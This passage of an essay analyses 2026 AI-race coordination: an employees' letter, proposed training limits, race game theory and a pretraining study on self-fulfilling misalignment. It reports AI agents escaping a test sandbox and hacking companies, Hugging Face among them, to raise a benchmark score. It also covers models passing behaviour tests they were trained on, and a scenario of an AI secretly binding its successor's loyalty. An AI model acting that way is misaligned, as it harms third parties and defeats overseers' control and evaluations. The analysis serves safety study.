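The signatories agreed on rather little, however. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, didn't know whether anyone would ever need to slow AI development but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI signatory opposed stopping. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,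 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A rival could therefore infer from the letter that many people at OpenAI wanted the option to slow down, but not that OpenAI would use it.

### Objections to the letter

Nate Soares of MIRI was glad that the letter existed but found it far too mild. The first sentence reads that AI "could help create a dramatically better future, but that outcome is not guaranteed". Soares said that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge's chance of collapsing was small or very large, officials would close it immediately, and nobody would be impressed by a statement that better commutes were not guaranteed. He also disliked the phrase "emerging risks", because the public would think of today's models breaking into computer systems, while many signatories meant AI that could replace humanity. He argued that security measures would be useless against rapidly self-improving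 machines. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control.

This resembles Leahy and Alfour's complaint that people who privately want a halt ask for something milder in public. Mowshowitz agreed with several of Soares's points, but he thought the letter was deliberately ambiguous and that the word "stop" would have lost it many signatures. Suppose 1,200 people will sign a vague letter and 200 will sign a blunt one. The vague letter creates common knowledge that many people support a weak claim, and the blunt one that a few support a strong claim. If some mechanism has to exist before anyone can use it, the weak claim may be more useful at first. The risk is that politicians will think the weak claim is all the signatories believe.

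Others questioned the signatories' motives, seeing the letter as advertising or as an attempt to get regulations that favour large companies. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026), a Google engineer who had signed the letter responded that he knew some of the other signatories and believed they were sincere. He is probably right about the people he knew, but a sincere employee can also sign something that suits the company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording. This makes the letter weaker evidence of what employees would have written by themselves, but stronger evidence that OpenAI could accept it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it publicly.

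One of Mowshowitz's readers doubted that the letter would achieve much, because it was meant to change US government policy. The reader argued that open letters from employees work when they put pressure on managers, as when OpenAI's staff demanded that the board bring back Altman. By contrast, physicists who signed a letter against nuclear weapons had little political influence, even though physicists had built the weapons. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, found such letters extremely useful because policymakers know that they don't know which issues are important, and credible public signals give them cover to act.

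Axios called the companies' situation a classic prisoner's dilemma. If that is right, this is the version of the example in which talk alone fails, and no company would slow down merely because it learned that its rivals were worried. The letter's request for tools that could change the payoffs makes sense in that case. But the signatories did not specify the tools, and they left it to others to work out how to verify or enforce a slowdown.

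### What followed

The letter appeared in the middle of a busy year, as this timeline shows:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into other companies' systems |
| 28 July | Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| September | Amodei proposes a three-step plan for slowing down |
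| 29 September | AI companies sign a voluntary safety accord at the White House |
| 22 November | OpenAI's chief scientist proposes common limits on training |
| 30 November | Altman and Brockman propose that companies agree on capability limits |
| 4 December | Anthropic replies with its own figures and objections |

In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead whatever the consequences "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported this and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the letter. Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Resigning is a more convincing signal than signing a letter because it requires a much greater sacrifice. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had also signed, publicly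 supported Coxon and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

The US government did not seem persuaded. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same week, "We can't pause," because China wouldn't. New York legislator Alex Bores pointed out that technology companies have often said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits. If he is right, rivals should judge a company more by what it lobbies for than by the letters it endorses.

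Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic committed to do this without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because researchers could not have used the extra time well. He compared studying alignment in the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

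The White House accord was more cautious. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists xAI, which was missing from the employees' letter, among the six, and reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Outside audits could help to verify a slowdown later, but the companies had not agreed to slow down.

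In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also described another way companies influence each other, which he calls a "race to the top". When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to mention the practice to the companies they turned down. He reported that once a few candidates had done this, the other companies almost always became much more interested in the practice.

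Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked this but cautioned that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may say they care about the practice, and other companies may then overestimate how much it matters to recruits. He also objected that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, so it encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. Amodei acknowledged that being ahead speeds up the field.

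### The letter or the incidents?

Two other developments could also explain what followed the letter. On 21 July, a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed a security breach by its own AI agents. The agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. One of the companies was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and it had discovered and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The second development was that AI research was speeding up, which Anthropic had warned about in June.

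In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI's growing contribution to its own development and the Hugging Face incident had convinced him to slow down. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He borrowed the phrase "pacing the frontier" and linked to the letter, which he had signed two months earlier, but did not list it among his reasons. His account and Altman's both suggest that the incident changed the leaders' minds more than the letter did.

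The incident probably also led more people to sign the letter, which makes it partly a result of the same events that influenced the companies' leaders.

The letter could still have had an effect of its own. The break-in showed every company that AI agents were dangerous, but it did not show what researchers at rival companies wanted to do about it. After 28 July, anyone at OpenAI could see that hundreds of people at Anthropic and Google wanted the means to slow down, and those people could see the same about OpenAI. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher, was glad to find "consensus across labs". Kokotajlo raised his estimate of how likely the world was to choose a safer path, largely because of the letter, but he was one of its intended readers. Nobody has shown that the letter led any company to a decision it would not have made after the incident alone.

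The letter's clearest effect may have been on vocabulary. OpenAI and Anthropic both later wrote about "pacing" instead of pausing, and a shared word for a policy makes it easier to negotiate. But since OpenAI helped write the letter, the word may have spread partly from the company to its employees, not from employees to the company.

### Negotiating a limit in public

By November, the companies were discussing a specific limit. Pachocki suggested basing it partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts each new token (a word or piece of a word). Companies usually report its logarithm, called the loss. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 is a perplexity of about 2.7, as if the model were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens each time. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of about 2.

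*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that Pachocki, the chief scientist, proposed that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone was a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. The article gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

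*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out a flaw in limits based on loss per token. Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If the first divides the passage into 120 tokens, its loss is 1.0 per token. If the second divides it into 160, its loss is only 0.75. A rule that stopped training when loss fell below 0.8 per token would stop the second developer but not the first. Dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead of tokens would remove this problem, as long as both developers tested their models on the same text.

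On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI could surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They also wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". The Rupture Brief pointed out that they named no outside body to check that companies kept to the limits.

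Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later. He published Anthropic's own loss figures, but they can't be compared with other companies' figures because each company measures loss on its own private code. His more serious objection was that the limit would apply to the wrong stage of training. Companies first train a model to predict text, and perplexity measures how well it does this. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. If an agreement limited only the first stage, companies would put more effort into the second, which Kaplan thought might be more dangerous. An agreement based on loss alone would also have treated two of OpenAI's older models, GPT-4o and o1, as equals, because both had almost the same loss, about 0.904, even though they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Kaplan also raised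 the idea of evaluators working inside the companies.

This exchange is modest evidence that open discussion helps companies coordinate. In less than two weeks, a critic outside OpenAI and a senior scientist at its main rival found problems that could have ruined an agreement. Both companies also released figures they might otherwise have kept private. The companies could have found the same problems in a private negotiation, since Anthropic's scientists presumably know how their own models divide text. But outsiders could not then have judged whether a company was proposing a limit that happened to suit it. By 4 December, the two companies had discussed how to measure a limit but had not agreed on one.

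### Conditional pledges

A company that fears slowing down alone can promise to slow down only if others do. In the harder version of the two-developer example, racing against a developer that slows is worth 5, and no belief about the other developer makes slowing worthwhile. Suppose each developer can sign a pledge that takes effect only if both sign, and that inspectors would prevent anyone from breaking it. If both sign, both slow and each gets 4. Otherwise, both race and each gets 2. A developer therefore can't lose by signing, whatever it believes about the other.

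This result depends almost entirely on enforcement. If a developer could sign and then secretly race, it would get 5 and the other would get 0. Anthropic's June statement fits this analysis. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic thought a credible slowdown would require well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had done so. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) adds that it would also need rules for when a pause should start and end, and somebody to oversee it. Anthropic argued that a company that paused alone would mainly hand the lead to a competitor.

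With more companies, the pledges can support each other or collapse together. Suppose that, of five companies, one will slow down if at least one other does, two will if at least two others do, one will if at least three others do, and one will if all four others do. Publishing these conditions shows that a joint slowdown would satisfy all five. If the most demanding company refuses, the other four can still go ahead, because each has three partners. But if one of the companies that needs two partners also refuses, the company that needs three drops out. The other company that needs two then has only one partner, so it drops out too, and the last company drops out because it has no partner left. Publishing the conditions would make such a chain easier to predict and show negotiators which company to persuade first.

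The proposals of 2026 contain parts of such a scheme. Pachocki's limits would allow a company to go further once monitoring improved, but they would still depend on other developers committing to them. Amodei promised unconditionally to admit evaluators, which gives up some secrecy but makes Anthropic's later promises easier for rivals to verify. His second step, for companies to limit the rate of progress together, is harder because some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. An OpenAI employee who signed the July letter also named antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, as one obstacle.

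### Learning from competitors

A pledge to use adequate safeguards means little if nobody agrees on what counts as adequate. For this reason, Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that the discussion of verifying companies' safety claims was premature. She wrote that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI were too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove. Researchers had no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model could do well on tests of its behaviour because its training had taught it to pass them. She thought companies and outside investigators first had to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they could.

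She expected three benefits. The first was common knowledge between companies. To agree on standards, companies need to know what their competitors do in enough detail to test it on their own systems. Sharing such details privately is socially and legally difficult, so "the public channel is actually the main way competitors learn about each others' work." Researchers at AI companies often told her that they read other companies' papers and risk reports to find out how those companies monitored their models or trained them to behave well.

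The second benefit is that scientists outside the companies could take part. They would suffer from a catastrophe too, but they have much less to gain from faster progress than company employees do. Cotra expected that standards these scientists helped write would balance safety and speed very differently. The third benefit is that readers could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers can't easily tell whether the investigation was good, and a company can get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

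Cotra accepted that a private programme for sharing evidence between companies could in theory provide the first benefit, but wrote that people had tried this and found it very difficult. A private programme would not provide the other two. This is a better argument for publication than common knowledge alone, because two companies can create common knowledge in a closed meeting.

Cotra based her claim about the main channel on her own conversations and did not compare it with other channels. Employees change companies and have friends at rival ones, so some of what they know must spread that way. But a friend's description is unlikely to include enough detail to reproduce a training method, and anyone who shared that much might break a contract. Cotra also admitted that the public channel works worse than it should, because published reports usually leave out the practical details that competitors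 need most.

Companies can learn from incidents that other companies disclose. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI published an account of it, and METR investigated and released its own report on 26 August. Amodei could then argue that every frontier company should behave as if the incident had happened to it. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had settled the matter privately, Anthropic would have had less reason to think its own agents might do something similar.

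METR's report also has limits that Cotra accepts. It included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code that METR had used. She thought a careful reader could still interpret the findings about as well as she could. Outsiders generally have to trust that the evaluators are not lying about what they found. Evaluators also have limited time and must negotiate redactions with the company. These limits can be severe, as with Anthropic's redactions to METR's November report on the company's accelerating research.

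That kind of evidence complicates her argument. A description of how a company monitors its agents mostly helps others to be safer. Evidence that AI research is accelerating matters just as much to anyone who wants to negotiate a limit on its pace, but it also contains hints about how to accelerate. Companies can create common knowledge about their monitoring fairly easily. To do the same for acceleration, they may have to rely on evaluators who see the evidence at several companies and publish comparable conclusions. Each company would then learn roughly where the others stand, but not how they got there.

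## Whether talking about the danger brings it closer

Some critics think public warnings about AI helped start the race that companies are now discussing how to slow. Warnings might do this by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become, or by showing competitors how close they are to one another. Another, stranger worry is that AI models learn to misbehave from text predicting that they will.

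### Founders and funders

On 3 February 2023, Sam Altman tweeted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning that AGI could kill everyone, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the tweet, which the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduced, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had interested "many of us" in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when the idea was far from respectable, and was "critical in the decision to start openai".

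The part about DeepMind has the most support. Two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met the investor Peter Thiel at the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran, and Thiel became their first major backer. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *The toxoplasma of AGI doom and capabilities* adds that Legg had won a cash prize from the institute and discussed its strategy on his blog. In *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, the journalist Hagey (2025) also credits Yudkowsky with inspiring a DeepMind founder and influencing Thiel's early investments in AI.

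Warnings explain only part of this, though. As Hagey recounts, Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, so some of what he passed on was enthusiasm. Legg had his own interest in the subject and did much to popularise the term "AGI". The LessWrong commenter thought that Legg and the early LessWrong writers came out of the same circle of ideas, which doesn't mean that one influenced the other. Yudkowsky could also have introduced people at a conference even if he had never written about the danger.

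The evidence about OpenAI is weaker. Altman knows his own motives, but he made the claim in reply to a critic who had recently blamed people like him for humanity's coming doom, and he may have enjoyed the irony. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* repeats the claim but quotes Altman for it, so it isn't independent evidence. Hagey also describes Thiel's influence on Altman, who was then running the startup incubator Y Combinator. Thiel's complaint that technological progress had stalled encouraged Altman to back more ambitious technology, including AI. The two also discussed DeepMind's progress.

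Fear of AI probably mattered more than excitement about it in the founding of Anthropic. The unsigned essay *Defection logic in the AI arms race* argues that distrust of Google was one reason for starting OpenAI, and that distrust of OpenAI led to Anthropic. Each group of founders cited safety and added a well-funded competitor. The essay is a weak source for anybody's motives, but the pattern fits what is known of Amodei, who already worried about information hazards when he worked at OpenAI. Less public discussion would hardly have prevented Anthropic's founding, because its founders had seen the most capable models of the time from the inside and could have drawn their own conclusions.

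It is hard to say what would have happened if nobody had warned about AI. So few people took AGI seriously that a handful of enthusiasts could have made a large difference. According to Fortune (2025), Altman recalled that pursuing it could ruin a career and said, "It's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014". But large companies had commercial reasons to work on AI anyway. Bostrom noted in 2017 that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Some of those programmes may have existed only because of DeepMind's success, so the survey doesn't show how many there would have been without it.

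Suppose that without the introduction to Thiel, DeepMind would have found its first investor two years later. AGI would not necessarily arrive two years later, because progress also depends on computing power and on research elsewhere. If other groups had made up three quarters of the lost time, the introduction brought AGI forward by six months. We have to weigh that against the roughly 1,100 people who now work full-time on AI safety and governance. If nobody had warned about the danger, many of them would presumably be doing something else, and the leading companies might have had founders who gave no thought to safety. It is debatable how much that would have mattered, since the founders who did think about safety are racing too.

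Warnings about AI probably do less harm now than they may have done in 2010, because an attention hazard is greatest when few people have noticed the danger or opportunity being discussed. By January 2025, investors had valued OpenAI at about $157 billion, so people no longer needed warnings about extinction to learn that AGI might be valuable.

### Knowing how close the rivals are

Warnings might also make an existing race more dangerous. People who argue this often cite *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which found that teams take more risks when they know more, but in its model they know more about capability, not about danger.

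Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

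Suppose first that there are n teams and nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All of them choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the gain is seε/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

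s = μ ÷ (en)

or s is 1 if that number is larger than 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x ÷ (en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risks. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's choice depends only on its lead over the second team, Δ. It chooses a safety level of Δ ÷ e, which means it abandons nearly all its precautions when a rival is close.

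These formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | High enmity, capability matters a lot (e = 1, μ = 2) | Lower enmity, capability matters less (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns. In the second, however, it is safer for teams to know everything than to know only about themselves.

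Individual cases vary a good deal from the averages. In the first column, suppose the teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25 percent. If each team knows both capabilities, the leader sees that it is only 0.3 ahead, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. But if the second team's capability is 0.4, a leader who knows this can choose complete safety and stay ahead, whereas one who doesn't still runs a 25 percent risk.

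The same model applies to the complaint that safety-minded founders added competitors. If every team's capability is known and the other values are those in the first column, adding a third team raises the risk from 42 to 53 percent. If the three teams are also friendlier, with enmity at 0.5, the risk falls to 32 percent. So an extra company could make the race safer if its arrival also made the companies care less about which of them won. There is little sign that OpenAI and Anthropic had that effect on each other.

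Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team already knows exactly how likely a disaster is at each level of safety, so their result doesn't cover what happens when people learn about the danger itself. A team that wrongly thought precautions were useless would drop them all, and telling it the truth could only make it more careful. The result is therefore a reason to hesitate before publishing how far each company has got, but not a reason to keep quiet about how AI could cause a catastrophe. These two kinds of information can overlap, because someone who describes a model's new way of evading tests also reveals something about what the model can do.

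Even the result about capabilities depends on an assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. In their model, a parameter m sets how much a lead matters, and the first of two states wins with probability

e^(m × k₁) ÷ (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

where k₁ and k₂ are the states' scores and e is now the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62 percent chance of winning if m is 1 and a 99 percent chance if m is 10. Public information still makes close races worse and lopsided ones safer. But when a small lead doesn't settle the outcome, the second effect is larger, and it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

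Ignorance of a rival's progress has done harm at least once. Many scientists supported the American atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany was ahead. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

Neither model lets competitors respond to each other as the race goes on, but two models by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) do. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms can each stop for good at any time. If a firm can see immediately that its rival has stopped, it may stop too. If the news takes too long to arrive, a firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues, so both may race until disaster strikes. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches a similar conclusion about firms that can slow down and speed up again. When firms can hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them, one can build a larger lead before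 the other reacts, which makes cheating more tempting.

This is nearly the reverse of the 2013 result. I think the later models fit the present race better, because AI companies watch and react to each other's releases over years. The older model may better describe a final sprint in which nobody has time to react. Even in the later models, transparency doesn't always help. If each firm only moderately trusts the other to be rational, quicker news means each loses less by waiting for the other to stop first, so both may wait.

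### Knowing how dangerous the race is

In these later models, knowledge of danger usually slows firms down. A firm in *Racing to Ruin* keeps going while the rate at which further progress raises its profits exceeds the hazard, which is the rate at which disaster threatens to wipe the firms out. In one example, the rate of profit growth is 0.8 when the firms are level, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and rises by about half with each unit of time. The firms stop after 3.5 units at the latest, or 1.7 if the hazard starts at 0.4. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms know the true hazard, but a real company can act only on its estimate. Convincing its leaders that AI is twice as dangerous as they thought should therefore have much the same effect as doubling the hazard.

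*Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds that firms will race if they believe the risk is low and won't if they believe it is high. In between, they may or may not race, depending on what each expects the other to do. Suppose safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and racing together at top speed raises both firms' profits by 10 percent a year. Both then do better by keeping pace with safety research once the hazard of racing is above 5 percent a year, though one of them may still cheat.

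But people who warn about AI usually claim both that a superintelligence would be very dangerous and that somebody can build one. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, found that these claims push governments in opposite directions. In their model, a state that races takes a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If a safe victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −C, a state that is sure of winning can expect 0.85 − 0.15C. This is negative if the state thinks catastrophe would be more than about 5.7 times as bad as victory would be good. But states race more readily when they are confident that superintelligence is possible, and some doubt about this widens the range of cases in which both states would rather pause.

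Whether warnings slow a race also depends on how states see defeat. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that rational players may race even if they accept that everyone could die, because whoever comes second has no control over the outcome, and a small chance of controlling AGI is better than none. The conclusion follows if losing to a rival is almost as bad as extinction, but not if the loser would still live reasonably well. Someone who wants warnings to slow the race therefore has to persuade governments that they would survive a rival's victory but not an accident.

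Understanding the danger may also not be enough to prevent a race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that in a large enough market, firms race even though they know that achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

People playing for money respond surprisingly little to risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played an AI race game in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step by developing AI safely or one and a half steps by developing it unsafely. Unsafe choices also paid more right away, but they raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

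The researchers expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. The other player's behavior mattered much more. In the fullest statistical models, a rival's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafely in the next round. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. If companies behave like this, news that a competitor is neglecting safety could undo much of the effect of careful arguments about danger. But the comparison is loose, because the setback in the game hit only the player who had taken the risk, and humanity's survival was not at stake.

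### Forecasts and self-fulfilment

Public forecasts describe both the danger and the race, and readers can take either message from them. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting that AGI was likely within a few years. He worried about losing control of AI, but he also wrote, in a passage quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". In terms of the models, he was telling the American government that it must not come second.

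Five months later, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Aschenbrenner had popularised that sort of argument, but the commission had worried about Chinese technology for years, and it might well have recommended the same thing without him.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), object that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. A government that publicly calls AGI a contest for survival gives its rival a good reason to see it the same way. This objection counts more against talk of a race than against talk of risk, although Aschenbrenner's essays contained both. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the danger harder.

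*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has two endings, one in which the race continues and another in which developers slow down. Kokotajlo and colleagues stated that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios, but they could not control what readers would remember. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

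*AI 2027* could have helped to bring about the future it described only if somebody acted differently because of it. The companies were unlikely to learn much from the scenario, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already publicly predicted AGI within five years. They were also better forecasters than most. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, while AI experts, the public and even people with excellent forecasting records had expected slower progress than actually occurred. Governments and investors probably had more to learn from *AI 2027* than the companies did.

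Progress has not simply followed the AI 2027 scenario either. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the measurable things they had predicted were happening at about 65 percent of the expected pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. After METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule.

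Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been below 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their model. All of them now expected an AI better than the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also estimated a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

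If companies had been using *AI 2027* as a plan, its writers would probably have been less surprised by the result. Their surprise is only weak evidence that the scenario didn't speed things up, since a forecast can do that without anyone following it closely. But nobody has identified a company that spent more or moved faster because of the scenario, and a much simpler explanation for the speed-up is that AI had become good at AI research.

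Lifland and colleagues called for a pause or a substantial slowdown, ideally across the whole industry and followed by an international agreement. But in the same update they warned that China could probably steal the method of training such an AI, and perhaps the AI itself. An official could read that warning as an argument for stopping, for better security, or for getting further ahead. The forecasts do reach officials. Croxton (2026) reported them in *‘I was seriously wrong’* for Nextgov/FCW, a news site about technology in the US government.

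Concern can also spread between countries. In November 2026, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?". The essay warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post "Trump on superintelligence", Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

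One essay doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything, and the year's incidents may have influenced the essay more than Western writers did. But American officials who refuse to pause usually assume that China doesn't share the worry. If more writing like this appears in Chinese party journals, that assumption will be harder to defend. American officials could only learn about the worry expressed in the essay because it was public.

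### AI models as readers

Researchers wanted to know whether models that had read a lot about treacherous AI would choose treachery. They gave Claude passages such as the one in *AI 2027* where an AI called Agent-4 secretly tries to make its successor loyal to itself. Claude turned these into test questions asking what an AI would do in the same position.

Self-fulfilling misalignment is the idea that writing about dangerous AI could make AI more dangerous. Language models learn by predicting text, much of it from the internet, which often portrays AI systems as lying, resisting being switched off or taking over the world. Some of these portrayals come from fiction and some from safety research. A model that is told it is an AI assistant may then predict that an AI assistant would behave badly, and behave that way.

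Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of this. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on about 550 billion tokens of text. One model got ordinary text. For another, they used a list of terms to filter out most discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of other intelligent non-humans, which removed about 9 percent of the documents. Two more got ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, that described AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems chose the bad option in one model's documents and the good option in the other's.

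The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. The invented documents covered the same situations as the questions based on articles, podcasts and similar sources. The researchers wrote no documents for the questions based on textbooks, so these show whether a lesson carried over to new situations. The models chose the bad option this often:

| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
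|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI does affect how a model behaves, at least in this test. Adding many bad examples made only a small difference, and none on the textbook questions, while good examples made a very large difference to both.

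Before releasing a model, companies train it further to be helpful and avoid harm. When Tice and colleagues did this to all four models and told them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on text about good AI chose the bad option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the one trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on extra stories about bad AI now also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that it had learned to recognise bad behaviour, which made the behaviour easier to train away. Earlier work on toxic language had found something similar. But when Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only near the end of the initial training, some of the harm survived the further training.

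These models were far smaller than the ones frontier companies sell, and picking between two written options is very different from running a company's computers for a week. The good examples also didn't prevent a known problem in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the effect exists, but it provides little evidence of how large the effect is in a frontier model, which gets much more extensive training afterwards.

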